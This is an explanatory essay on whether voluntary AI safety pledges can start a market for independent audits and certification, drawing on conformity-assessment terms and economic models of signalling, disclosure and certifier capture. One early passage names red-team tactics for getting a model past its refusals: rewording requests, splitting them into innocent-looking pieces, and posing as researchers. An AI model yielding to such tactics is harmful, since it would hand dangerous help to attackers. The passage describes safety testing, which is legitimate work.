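# Voluntary AI safety commitments as market signals for certification, and their limits

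## What a safety pledge, an audit and a certificate are

An AI safety pledge, or voluntary commitment, is a public promise that an AI company makes about its own conduct without being legally required to. Typically the company promises to test new models for danger before releasing them, and sometimes to let outsiders look at the tests. A pledge is easy to announce, and the people who read it can rarely see whether the company keeps it. Certification is one way to check. An independent body examines the company and, if satisfied, publishes a statement that the company meets a specified standard. If customers, insurers or courts then treat certified developers better than uncertified ones, developers have a commercial reason to seek certification, and the pledge has helped to start a market in independent checking.

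The companies in question are frontier developers, which build general-purpose AI models at or near the state of the art. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by several dozen researchers for outside audits of these companies, puts the cut-off at one year behind the best current performance. The researchers think a developer that passes a rigorous audit should find it easier to win corporate and government contracts and to get insurance, and would have evidence to show in court if something went wrong. Much of this is still a forecast, as they write that frontier AI auditing in their full sense does not yet exist.

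### What developers test for

In safety testing, a developer checks whether a model can do serious harm and whether its safeguards hold. Brundage and colleagues group the dangers into four kinds: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks or making biological weapons; behaviour that neither the developer nor the user intended, such as permanently deleting critical files; theft of models or customer data; and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence.

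To test what a model can do, testers might build a practice computer network, give the model the tools a hacker would have, tell it to break in, and record how far it gets over many attempts. Where they can, they first remove the training that makes the model refuse such requests, to measure its full ability. If the model takes over the network without help, the developer has grounds to restrict who may use it, or to delay release until the safeguards are stronger.

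A test of safeguards examines the finished product, with its refusals in place. In a red-team exercise, testers act as attackers and try to get the model to do something it should refuse, such as explain how to make a dangerous virus more contagious. They reword the request, break it into innocent-looking pieces, or pose as vaccine researchers. They then record which attempts succeeded and how much effort they took. The results depend heavily on the testers' skill, so a reader can learn very little from the claim "our red team found no serious problems" without knowing who was on the team, how long they had and what they were allowed to try.

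Outsiders seldom know whether a developer tested its system rigorously before release. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, give this as an example of a "Potemkin attribute", a quality of a product that nobody can detect without inside information. A customer may use a model every day for a year without learning how rigorously it was tested.

### Who does the checking

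Engineers and trade officials settled the vocabulary for such checks long before anyone applied it to AI. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a joint glossary from two international standards bodies, gives the formal definitions, which depend on who does the checking.

In a first-party assessment, a company assesses its own product, either itself or through an outside consultant it controls. In a second-party assessment, a customer or someone else with a user's interest in the product assesses it, such as a bank that tries out a model before buying it. ISO/IEC also count government purchasing offices and consumer-protection regulators as second parties. In a third-party assessment, the body assessing the product is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest in the product.

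An audit is an objective assessment of how far something meets specified requirements, based on information the auditor gathers. The requirements must be set before the audit starts so that the auditor knows what information to gather. For frontier AI developers, a third-party audit is an examination of a company's claims or practices by an independent body with access to non-public information. An academic who tests a chatbot through its public website may learn a lot, but this is not an audit of the company because the academic lacks that access.

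An audit produces findings, which can be bad or stay private. Certification goes further, because a third party, the certifier, assesses the company and publishes a statement that a product, process or organisation meets a stated standard. If the company issues the statement about itself, ISO/IEC calls it a "declaration". Accreditation is a separate body's formal recognition that a certifier is competent and impartial. ISO notes that accreditation is not compulsory and that a certifier without it may still be reputable. ISO does not issue certificates itself, so when a company advertises an "ISO certificate", the buyer has to find out which body issued it.

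A bicycle helmet sold in the United States is a good example, partly because American law uses some of these words differently. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates household goods, and its *Bicycle Helmets Business Guidance* describes a federal standard for how well a helmet must protect a rider's head in a fall or crash. According to CPSC's *General Certificate of Conformity*, the maker of an adult helmet may do the testing itself, and then issues a certificate of that name. In ISO/IEC's terms, this "certificate" is a declaration, because the maker issues it about its own product. A bicycle-hire firm that drops a few sample helmets on concrete before ordering a thousand is doing second-party assessment.

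The rules are stricter for products meant for children aged 12 or younger. CPSC requires tests by a third-party laboratory that it accepts, and under CPSC's *Lab Accreditation* an accreditation body must first confirm that the laboratory is competent. The maker still signs the certificate, based on the laboratory's results. An inspector who visited the factory and checked its quality controls against a written standard would be conducting an audit. If an independent body then published a statement under its own name that the helmet met the standard, that would be certification in ISO/IEC's sense.

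The word "certificate" on a document means little unless the reader knows who signed it and who vouches for the signer. AI models are also harder to certify than helmets. A helmet stays as it was when it left the factory, and anyone can look up what it has to withstand. Developers keep changing their models after release, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They also find few substantive standards in existing AI regulation, which mostly requires companies to have a safety policy and leaves much of its content to them.

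### Early proposals for AI

Proposals to apply these tools to AI go back several years. In *FactSheets*, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) at IBM proposed that suppliers of AI services publish declarations covering each service's performance, safety, security and origin. The scheme would start out voluntary and suppliers would do their own testing, because the team thought compulsory outside checks against immature requirements might stifle a young industry. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) went further in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that others could check against evidence, and to give third-party auditors privileged access to confidential material. They left open who would pay for the audits and recommended a task force to study the question. Cihon and colleagues then examined certification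 itself and drew on management research to identify two ways it fails: a company can hold the certificate without meeting the criteria, or it can meet criteria that do nothing to solve the problem they were meant to address.

### From a pledge to a market in certificates

For a pledge to end in a working market for certified safety testing, five things have to happen in turn.

1. A company makes a claim that somebody could check. "We take safety seriously" gives an auditor nothing to work with. "We will run the network break-in test on every new model before release and publish the score" does. Even a precise pledge has limits, and ISO/IEC have separate words for them: an auditor can verify a claim about what has already happened, such as whether the developer ran the test, but can only confirm the plausibility of a claim about future use, such as whether the model will be safe in the hands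 of its customers. The process stops here if the pledge is too vague to break, or if the company rewrites it as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

2. Customers, insurers, investors or governments ask for proof. Cihon and colleagues conclude that voluntary programmes can succeed without regulation where this demand exists. It may not. Brundage and colleagues note that some frontier developers give little priority to business customers, and name one, Safe Superintelligence Inc., that may not be seeking outside users at all. Insurers can write AI-related harm out of their policies instead of asking how likely it is, and some have begun to. There is also a plainer problem. The victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack are mostly not the developer's customers, so a buyer who looks only to its own interest has little reason to ask about the risk to them.

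3. Certifiers enter the market. They need a standard to certify against, staff who understand the technology, and access to the company's secrets. They also need income, which usually comes from the company under examination. In this arrangement, auditee pays, the company chooses its examiner as well as paying it, and a strict examiner may lose business to a lenient one. The supply of certifiers can fail in another way too: auditors are small next to the developers they examine, and fear of lawsuits may lead them to turn down the riskiest systems, which are the ones that most need examining.

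4. The certificate pays. The developer can charge more, sell more, insure itself more cheaply or defend itself better in court, and the gain exceeds the cost of the audit. For buyers to pay extra, the certificate has to work as a signal: an observable act that tells others about a hidden quality because it costs less, or pays more, for those who have the quality. When a careless developer can get the same certificate just as easily, buyers learn nothing from it and have no reason to pay for it. A heavy assessment has its own drawback, since developers that would pass may decide not to bother. As for the courts, a statement of conformity carries no legal guarantee of its own, and any protection has to come from legislators or judges. They could be too generous. Brundage and colleagues think that a broad shield from liability in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

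5. Other developers follow, because they are losing sales or paying more for insurance without a certificate. Or they do not follow, and release their models sooner and more cheaply while the certified company bears the cost. That exposes the market to adverse selection, its tendency to attract the worse participants when outsiders cannot tell good from bad: careful developers spend more on safety, and careless ones make much the same claims for less. There is room for free riding as well, where a company enjoys the reputation that a joint scheme brings to the industry without bearing its costs. The damage from an accident spreads in the same way. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is the example Brundage and colleagues give of a single failure that can set back a whole industry, safer companies included.

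A government can intervene at several of these points, for instance by refusing to buy uncertified systems, and then the result is no longer purely a product of the market. A flourishing market for certificates also doesn't prove that anyone is safer, because buyers may value a certificate whose criteria miss the main danger. If a standard required developers only to run a test, regardless of the result, a developer could qualify with a model that broke into every practice network in the test.

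On 3 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The promises remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies also have until 31 January 2027 to put internal minimum standards for their safety controls in place, but none of the deadlines is for obtaining a certificate.

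## Theory: when a pledge or a certificate tells buyers anything

Since 1970, economists have built models of markets in which sellers know more about quality than buyers do. The models give fairly exact conditions under which a promise or a certificate should change what buyers pay. In a made-up example, a safe AI system is worth 100 to a buyer and an unsafe one 40. Half the developers have safe systems, and each developer knows which kind it has, but buyers cannot tell. A system picked at random is worth 70 on average, so nobody will pay more than 70 for either kind.

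### The market for lemons

At a price of 70, the careless developer's system sells for 30 more than it is worth, and the careful developer's for 30 less. If a safe system costs 75 to build and run, its developer loses 5 on every sale and leaves the market. Buyers realize that only unsafe systems remain, and the price drops to 40. No safe system is sold, even though some buyers would have paid 90 for one and the developer would have accepted.

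*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) makes this argument about used cars, whose owners know whether they are selling a bad car, or "lemon". In its numerical example, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price p, owners offer only cars whose quality is below p. The average quality of those cars is p/2, so they are worth an average of three-quarters of p to buyers, which is less than the price. This is true at any price, so nobody buys a car.

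AI developers are unlikely to face a collapse that complete, because only part of a model's quality is hidden. Customers can see how well it writes or programs. Akerlof also describes a milder effect that is probably more relevant. When buyers judge by the average, the reward for one seller's good quality is mostly shared among all sellers. Suppose five of ten developers have safe systems, and the average value is 70. If a sixth spends 30 to make its system safe, the average rises to 76. All ten can now charge 6 more, including the four whose systems are still unsafe, while the sixth developer loses 24 overall.

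Akerlof lists several institutions that counteract the problem. Guarantees move the risk to the seller, brand names let disappointed customers avoid the same seller next time, and licences and diplomas certify skills that an employer cannot see. Certification of AI systems would belong on this list. Akerlof also warns that such institutions are large by nature and can gain power of their own, which is relevant to the later discussion of certifiers' interests.

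### Promises that cost nothing

From here on, assume that both kinds of developer have already built their systems and will sell at any price. Each can also publish a safety pledge, at no cost and with no penalty for breaking it. If buyers paid 100 to developers that pledged and 40 to the rest, a careless developer could earn an extra 60 by pledging, so it would pledge too. Half of the developers that pledge would then be safe, the same share as in the whole market, and the price would return to 70.

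Economists call such statements cheap talk. Cheap talk can inform when speaker and listener want the same thing, as when a driver signals a turn. But a careless developer wants buyers to believe it is careful. Buyers therefore learn nothing even from a careful developer's sincere pledge, because a careless one can make the same pledge just as easily and gain just as much from it.

The pledge would be informative if it cost careless developers more than careful ones. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows how this works with workers and employers. For example, half the workers might produce 1 and the other half 2, with employers unable to tell them apart. Education does not raise productivity in this model, but each unit costs a weaker worker 1 and a stronger worker 1/2, counting both money and effort. Employers pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches a certain threshold and 1 to everyone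 else. Reaching the threshold therefore raises a worker's pay by 1, which is worthwhile for weaker workers if the threshold is below 1 unit and for stronger workers if it is below 2. With any threshold between 1 and 2 units, only the stronger workers reach it, so employers are right to believe that those who do are more productive.

Spence notes that this difference in cost is necessary but not sufficient for signaling. If education came only in lumps of 1 or 3 units, nobody would signal, because the weaker worker would also buy the small lump and the large one would be too expensive even for the stronger worker. A signal can also persist without being useful. If employers pay 1.5 to workers with a little education and 1 to those without, both groups will buy up to half a unit to qualify for the higher wage. The education then doesn't distinguish between them, but workers keep buying it because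 they would be worse off without it. A safety document that every AI developer publishes, and that none would dare withdraw, could be a similar signal.

A pledge can meet Spence's condition if it puts enough of the developer's money at risk. Suppose a developer promises to pay victims 200 if its system causes an accident, and that careless developers' systems cause accidents half the time while careful developers' systems never do. The promise has an expected cost of 100 for a careless developer, more than the 60 it could gain by passing for safe, so only a careful developer makes it. But if a careless developer would go bankrupt after paying 80, its expected cost is only 40, and it makes the promise too.

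*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) studies that ceiling for firms that sell AI-assisted professional work and pledge to pay when their staff miss the AI's errors. In Bauer's model, a big insurance policy raises the ceiling, and so makes the pledge more informative, only if the insurer inspects the firm. Without inspection, the range of contracts over which one pledge separates good firms from bad is no wider than the firm's own capital allows, however large the policy. This is because an insurer that charges every firm the same premium removes most of the difference in cost that made the pledge a signal. Bauer, who works at a compliance company, derives this from theory and not from insurance records.

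*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock 2023) comes closest to a theory of such signals for AI developers specifically. Rosenstock counts as a signal anything observable that people use to judge whether a developer's work benefits society, from published principles to agreeing to an audit. On this account, a statement of good intentions works as a signal only if it accompanies good behaviour reliably enough for others to learn the connection. Rosenstock therefore asks how easily a company can send the signal without the conduct behind it, whether sending it puts companies at such a disadvantage that they would lose to competitors, and what happens once companies know that others are watching the signal.

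Rosenstock's paper adds to Spence's static model the idea that a signal's meaning can change over time. Buyers may learn a good deal about the first developer to invite outside testers. They learn less from the same announcement once a dozen developers have copied it, some of them giving testers only two days and no internal data. Rosenstock also points out that a signal can mislead without any intention to deceive, so buyers can doubt a company's pledge without accusing it of lying. The paper offers a framework and does not measure any company's signals.

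AI may be making easily produced signals less informative. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models job applicants who can buy AI help with written work. The help saves weaker applicants more effort, so stronger ones must either produce much more impressive work to stand out or accept that employers will treat everyone alike. Evidence that AI cannot easily replace, such as a supervised work trial, becomes more valuable. Vaccari does not discuss AI developers, but a safety policy is also written work, and a careless company can now produce a polished one quickly, while a test that someone else supervises is harder to imitate.

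### A test with a fee

Suppose a certifier offers a test for a fee of 20. Safe systems always pass, and unsafe ones pass with probability p because the test misses some problems. The timing of the fee determines whether the certificate separates developers of safe systems from developers of unsafe ones.

If the fee is due on application, a careless developer pays 20 for a chance p of selling at 100 instead of 40. That chance is worth 60p, so the developer stays out if p is below one-third. With p at one-quarter, the chance is worth 15 and costs 20, so careless developers do not apply. Only safe systems then carry the certificate, even though the test would pass a quarter of unsafe ones. Certified systems sell for 100, and the careful developer keeps 80 after the fee.

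If developers pay the fee only when they pass, a careless developer loses nothing by applying, so it always will. Suppose 100 developers take the same test. All 50 safe systems pass, along with a quarter of the 50 unsafe ones, or 12.5 on average. One in five certified systems is then unsafe, and buyers who know this pay 88. After the fee, a careful developer keeps 68, less than the 70 it earned without the scheme.

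| Arrangement | Certified price | Uncertified price | Safe developer keeps | Unsafe developer keeps, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme, or a free pledge | none | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Fee on application, p = 1/4 | 100 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Fee on passing, p = 1/4 | 88 | 40 | 68 | 47 |
| Fee on passing, p = 1/10 | 94.5 | 40 | 74.5 | 43.5 |

A careful developer would keep paying for a scheme that leaves it worse off, because if it dropped out alone, buyers would assume it had failed and offer 40. Spence found the same problem in hiring. When half the workers are of the stronger kind, everyone, including the strong workers, would be better off if nobody signalled. With the fee due on passing, the careful developer gains from the scheme only if fewer than one in five unsafe systems pass.

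A certifier can also make failure expensive without charging an application fee. If it charged only developers that passed but published the names of those that failed, and each of those lost 14 in business as a result, the careless developer in the example would again not apply. Cihon and colleagues similarly conclude from management research on certification that applicants will meet the criteria in substance only if failing an assessment hurts their reputation or sales.

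Separating careful from careless developers has not yet improved safety, because the same systems are in use as before, at different prices. Before the scheme, a careful and a careless developer together earned 140. With the fee due on application, they earn 120, and the other 20 is spent on testing. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, find the same in their model, where every good is sold with or without a certificate, so spending on certification is socially wasteful. The information becomes useful when somebody acts on it, for instance when a buyer keeps an unsafe system away from dangerous work, or a developer improves its product because doing so is now profitable.

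Suppose a careless developer can make its system safe for 30. Without a certificate, the system would still sell for about 70 after the repair, so the developer would gain nothing by making it. With a working certificate, the repaired system would sell for 100. After paying 20 for the test and 30 for the repair, the developer would keep 50, more than the 40 it gets as an uncertified seller, so it makes the repair. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) analyses a market where sellers choose their quality in this way, and finds that a certifier raises quality, but not to the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed.

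Certification also lowers the price that uncertified developers can charge, in this example from 70 to 40. This includes careful developers that cannot get tested, perhaps because certifiers have no time for small clients. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim show that certification can make the uncertified part of a market collapse, leaving welfare quite low.

### Harm to people outside the sale

The discussion so far has assumed that a system's safety affects only the buyer. But with dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, most of the harm falls on people who are not the developer's customers.

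If the gap of 60 in the example is expected damage and buyers bear only a quarter of it, an unsafe system costs its buyer 15 in expected damage and costs other people 45. The buyer values an unsafe system at 85 and a safe one at 100, so a certificate can add at most 15 to the price. The test costs 20, so no seller will certify, even if the test is perfect and every buyer understands it. The certificate would be worth its fee only if buyers bore more than a third of the damage.

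A cheaper test would not get careless developers to make their systems safe. At a fee of 10, careful developers might get certified, because the certificate is worth 15 to them. But a careless developer would have to spend 30 on repairs to gain at most 5 from certification after the fee. It therefore does not make the repairs, even though they would prevent damage of 60.

In practice the premium may be somewhat higher than this, because a bank may fear a scandal if a model it uses turns out to be dangerous, and some customers care about strangers. It could also be lower, since some buyers prefer a model that refuses less. But nothing in the market makes the premium match the harm to outsiders. Someone has to add the missing 45. A court could do so by making developers pay for damage to third parties, or a government could refuse to buy uncertified systems. Otherwise a certificate will mostly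 cover the dangers that customers face themselves, such as leaked data or deleted files.

### What silence tells buyers

According to an argument usually called unravelling, buyers need no scheme, because developers with good results will publish them and buyers can draw conclusions about the rest. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set it out in 1981. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) gives a plain version, in which the firm with the best news discloses it. Silence then shows that a firm does not have the best news, so the firm with the second-best news discloses too, and so on.

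Suppose five developers have systems worth 100, 85, 70, 55 and 40, and each knows its own system's value and can prove it for free. If none publishes proof, buyers pay each the average, 70. The developer at 100 therefore publishes and gets 100. The remaining four systems are worth 62.5 on average, so the developer at 85 publishes too. That lowers the average to 55, so the developer at 70 publishes, and then the one at 55. Only the last developer stays silent, and buyers can infer that its system is worth 40.

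The argument rests on several conditions, and real markets often lack one of them.

If disclosure requires proof that costs 20, the top two developers still publish. The one at 70 stays silent because it would keep only 50 after paying, while buyers offer 55 to developers that don't disclose. The unravelling therefore stops with three of the five silent, including a developer whose system is middling rather than bad.

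Some developers may have no result to show, a point Asseyer and Weksler trace to the economist Ronald Dye, writing in 1985. If half of each kind of system is untested in the earlier market of half safe and half unsafe systems, developers with a good result publish it. The silent ones are then a mixture of those with untested systems, worth 70 on average, and those that know their system is unsafe. Buyers who cannot tell them apart pay 60, so a developer with a bad result gets 20 more by hiding it than by publishing it. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes the same effect for tests that are sometimes inconclusive, because sellers with bad findings can hide among those with none. A developer could protect itself further by not running a test that might produce a bad result.

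The developer may also stay silent because it does not know what its audience wants to hear, a reason CLS Blue Sky Blog also discusses. For example, if a model is excellent at finding security holes, a software company may see a useful product while a regulator sees a danger, and the developer cannot publish the result to only one of them.

Even a company that publishes chooses what to show. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a furnace salesman with a chart of what one model costs over its whole life. Even if the figures are all correct, a careful customer would want to see the charts for the other models. Similarly, an AI developer may run forty safety tests and report only twelve. Buyers can infer something from the missing results only if they know that the tests exist, so a standard that fixes the list of tests in advance lets them infer more.

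### The certifier's own interests

The example has so far assumed that the certifier charges a fee and reports its result honestly. Most real certifiers are businesses, and the models' conclusions are less reassuring once certifiers can pursue profit.

A certifier with no competitors may prefer to reveal very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, shows that for a broad class of markets its most profitable policy is to report only whether quality meets some minimal standard, and that it can still take a large share of the gains. Suppose there is also a middling kind of developer worth 70, and each kind makes up a third of the market. If the certifier reports exact values for a flat fee and wants the middling developers as customers, it can charge at most 30, because they could sell uncertified for 40. The worst developers do not buy, so it earns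 20 per developer in the market. Raising the fee to serve only the best would earn it at most 15. If it instead passes everybody, certified systems sell for the average, 70, and buyers assume an uncertified one is the worst kind, worth 40. All three kinds will therefore pay up to 30 for a certificate. The certifier then earns 30 per developer without testing anything, and the certificate gives buyers no information about quality.

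This depends on buyers assuming the worst about any developer without a certificate, and they may not. But even if every developer in a market is certified, that evidently doesn't prove much. Lizzeri adds that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

Coarse grades can sometimes inform buyers better than exact ones. A more exact certificate can lead a profit-seeking certifier to charge so much that some sellers go without it. Asseyer and Weksler show that a regulator who wants buyers to know more may therefore do better with a standard that groups the lower results together, because every seller then gets certified. They point to Energy Star, a simple American label for efficient appliances, which covers 96 per cent of the dishwasher market, while only about half of American municipal bonds carry a credit rating, which is much finer. *Coarse Grades*, by Harbaugh and Rasmusen,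 reaches a similar result for a certifier whose only aim is to inform the public. Pass-or-fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing firm, typically keep the exact results confidential.

A certifier's freedom to choose what to reveal also complicates the advice about fees. With a fixed test, charging on application kept careless developers out. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) models a certifier that also chooses its disclosure rule. If a regulator then requires a flat fee regardless of the result, the certifier makes its certificates vaguer, so it earns the same profit as before and buyers know less. According to the paper, this does not hold when the certifier cannot adjust its disclosure to the fee, which is a reason for someone else to write the standard and decide what the certificate must state.

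A cruder danger is bribery, since a careless developer in the example would pay up to 60 for a false certificate. In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004), the certifier is deterred from selling one by the business it would lose once buyers found out. If it makes a profit of 15 on each honest test, it must expect more than four future tests to turn down 60. Honest certification therefore requires high fees, in some cases higher than a monopolist would otherwise charge. It also works best with a single certifier, because splitting the clients among several gives each less to lose.

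Strausz assumes that buyers discover the true quality after using the product. That assumption is reasonable for a film or a cut of beef, but much less so for the safety of an AI system against rare disasters. An unsafe model may do no visible harm for years, or people may blame the harm on someone else's mistake. If a false certificate has only a one in ten chance of ever being discovered, the certifier in the example needs forty future tests instead of four before honesty is more profitable. There are few frontier developers, and a specialist auditor might have only three or four of them as clients. Reputation therefore looks like a weak safeguard here unless someone also checks the certifier.

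A company can also get a favorable verdict without bribing anyone, by approaching several certifiers. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) model bond-rating agencies where the seller sees each rating first and pays only for the ones it wants published. In a broad range of cases, the market works less well with two agencies than with one, even though two should give investors more information. This is because the seller gets a second chance at a good rating and some investors take ratings at face value. If the example has two certifiers that make independent mistakes and charge only when a system passes, an unsafe system gets a certificate seven times in sixteen, up from one in four. Buyers who understand this lower the certified price from 88 to about 82, while the rest overpay.

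Bolton and colleagues propose that clients pay before they see the rating, and that every rating a client requests be made public. Payment in advance removes the agency's motive to inflate the rating, and publication stops the client from hiding a bad one. Bolton and colleagues concede that an agency paid in advance may put less effort into accuracy, so they also want oversight of its methods. Certifiers are unlikely to adopt the publication rule voluntarily. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) explain in *Fear of Rejection?* that certifiers tend not to name the applicants they reject because sellers want to avoid the stigma and secrecy can increase the certifier's market power.

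Lizzeri is more hopeful about competition between certifiers than Bolton and colleagues are, mainly because their models let the certifier do different things. In Lizzeri's model, the certifier commits to a rule about what it will reveal and follows it. In Bolton and colleagues' model, a rating agency can distort its report, and only concern for its reputation restrains it. AI auditing is closer to the second model as long as auditors can decide for themselves what counts as a pass. Competition would be less of a worry if there were a fixed public standard and someone checked that auditors applied it.

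Companies can also choose between standards. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) describes how the owner of a product or an idea picks among certifiers, some more sympathetic to the owner than others. Approval from a stricter certifier persuades users more but is harder to get. Owners of the most attractive products therefore choose the friendliest certifiers and make the fewest concessions to users. Suppose that buyers will switch to a new AI system only if they expect it to be worth at least 80. A newcomer whose system they rate at 70 needs a test that at least half of all unsafe systems would fail. A famous developer whose system they already rate at 94 can choose a certifier that fails nobody. If this carries over to AI, the best-known companies will feel the least pressure to choose a demanding standard, and their models are probably among those that most need one.

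Lerner and Tirole doubt that regulation would help much. They find that it cannot improve on private choices for mildly attractive products, and that partial regulation makes things worse for attractive ones. But their certifiers differ in how much they care about the quality users get. Harm to non-users would change this assessment, for the same reason that it made the certificate fail in the example.

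### What the models take for granted

These models assume that everyone knows the relevant probabilities. Buyers in the example know that half the systems are safe and that the test passes a quarter of the unsafe ones. The outcome depends on the second figure. If the fee is due on passing, a careful developer gains from the scheme when the test passes one in ten unsafe systems and loses when it passes one in four. For tests of frontier AI, nobody knows this figure with any confidence, and only experience with actual tests can supply it.

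They also mostly assume that the developer knows whether its own system is safe. Often it will not know without taking the test. If every developer in the example is equally ignorant and all of them take the test, five in eight pass and sell for 88, and the others sell for 40. The average is 70, exactly what they earned before, but each has paid 20 for the test. An ignorant developer will volunteer only if buyers are already suspicious of those that do not. Asseyer and Weksler instead start with sellers who do not know their own quality. In their model, a profit-seeking certifier sets its price so that some sellers remain ignorant.

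The labour market in Spence's model can settle on any of infinitely many education thresholds, some more wasteful than others, or on none at all. The outcome depends on what employers believe at the start, and the market may never correct those beliefs. By the same reasoning, two AI industries with identical companies and tests could end up with a respected certificate in one and no certificate in the other. A large customer might decide the outcome by announcing what it will pay for, but the theory cannot predict whether one will.

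Spence designed his signalling model for people who look for a job only a few times in their lives and so have no reputation for honest signalling to protect. There are few frontier developers, and they release new AI models several times a year. They risk their reputations by breaking a pledge if outsiders notice, so their promises could be more credible than Spence's simple model implies.

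## Theory: why rival firms pledge together, and what the threat of law does

The models so far give each developer its own reputation. In practice, outsiders often judge an industry as a whole. This gives competitors a reason to make promises together, but it also gives each one a reason to leave the work to the others. Companies may also pledge because they expect a law if they don't.

### Why one company's accident hurts its competitors

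After BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, an index of the energy industry's reputation fell by 25 per cent, although the accident was BP's alone. Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, give three reasons why competitors share a reputation. They use similar technology and practices, so people take one company's failure as a sign of what could happen at the others. Outsiders often lack the knowledge to tell the companies apart. And extreme events dominate people's impression of a group. All three reasons seem to apply to frontier AI.

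In a hypothetical market of ten developers, each has a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident every year, and any accident costs all ten 100 each in lost business. A developer that spends 5 on safety halves its own chance of an accident, which saves it 1 on average and saves the other nine a total of 9. If all ten spend 5, each saves 10. But any one of them could stop spending, keep its 5 and lose only 1. Each developer therefore wants the joint effort to exist but would rather not take part.

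Competitors also distrust each other. When a sweatshop scandal hit California's clothing industry in 1995, some companies tried to form an alliance against sweatshops, but their competitors suspected a commercial trick, and the attempts failed. Yue and Ingram still think such schemes can work if they can inspect, punish and exclude members. Their example is the New York Clearing House, an association of banks that limited the spread of distrust during bank panics. The bankers formed a close community and had cooperated before, which helped.

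The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and the American nuclear operators' institute, INPO, both followed major accidents. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other companies after a major crisis, and less after the industry set up a joint scheme. The reduced harm benefited the companies, but it doesn't show whether their plants became safer.

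### Voluntary programmes as clubs

A joint scheme can reduce free riding by offering members something that outsiders cannot have. In *Green Clubs*, Potoski and Prakash (2013) describe voluntary environmental programmes as clubs in the economist's sense. A golf club, for example, can keep out people who don't pay, and within limits one member's game doesn't spoil another's. Members of a green club share a brand, such as a logo that signals to customers that they pollute less.

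Members earn the use of the club's brand mainly by following its rules. ISO 14001, for example, is a standard for how a company manages its effect on the environment. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, cite initial costs of $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility for setting up the required system and having an outsider audit it. In return, a member can make a more believable claim than it could alone, because a company can change its own policy more easily than a club's rules.

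The brand keeps its value only if the club enforces those rules, because otherwise careless companies can use the logo too. Potoski and Prakash list three enforcement "swords": outside audits, publication of information about members, and sanctions, up to expulsion.

Strict rules make a club's brand mean more but put companies off joining, and few customers will recognise the logo of a tiny club. A club that everybody joins does little to distinguish the best companies. LEED, an American certificate for buildings, deals with this by awarding four grades, from Certified to Platinum. Among clubs run by government agencies, Nash finds that those offering the most relief from regulation tend to have the fewest members, and attributes this partly to how the agencies design them.

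This creates a problem for an industry that also wants to protect its shared reputation. The club should expel careless companies to make its brand informative, but an expelled AI developer can still cause an accident that damages the whole industry's reputation. The club therefore most needs to keep the careless companies if it wants to protect that reputation. Some trade associations make their programme a condition of membership, which gives them some influence over reluctant companies, but a developer can also leave the association.

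Members and customers also have to trust whoever controls the rules. An industry association might quietly weaken a standard once the standard has a good reputation, and a campaign group might tighten one after companies have spent money to join. Potoski and Prakash suggest giving outsiders a say in the rules or requiring large majorities to change them.

### Pledging to keep a law away

A company can gain more from avoiding a law than from displaying a certification logo. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) argues that because campaigning for a law is costly, companies can prevent a campaign by doing enough voluntarily that the further gain from a law isn't worth the effort. In the paper's data, companies cut toxic releases as membership of conservation groups, a rough measure of the threat of regulation, increased.

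Suppose a safety law would be worth 100 to the public, and a campaign for it would cost 30 and succeed with probability p. If companies have already pledged measures worth v, the public campaigns only if p × (100 − v) is more than 30.

| Chance that a campaign succeeds | Smallest pledge that prevents it | Public's expected gain from campaigning without a pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 70 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 |
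| 30% | 0 | 0 |

If companies keep the pledge, the public does at least as well as it would have by campaigning, and companies avoid a stricter law. But when the law is unlikely to pass, companies can prevent a campaign by promising very little. If the public cannot see whether companies keep their word, it can end up worse off than if it had campaigned. With an even chance of a law, this happens when companies promise 40 and deliver 10.

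Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, model a regulator who negotiates with a company under the threat of a law. Suppose the law would require 10 units of safety work, the best amount for society, and q units cost the company q². If the law has an even chance of passing, the company expects to pay 50 without a deal, so it would accept a deal for 7 units, which cost 49. At a 90 per cent chance it would accept 9 units, and at 10 per cent only 3. Segerson and Miceli find that with one company, a deal that benefits both sides always exists, and that the deal is generally stronger when the law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the deal can reach the best level for society, but this is not guaranteed.

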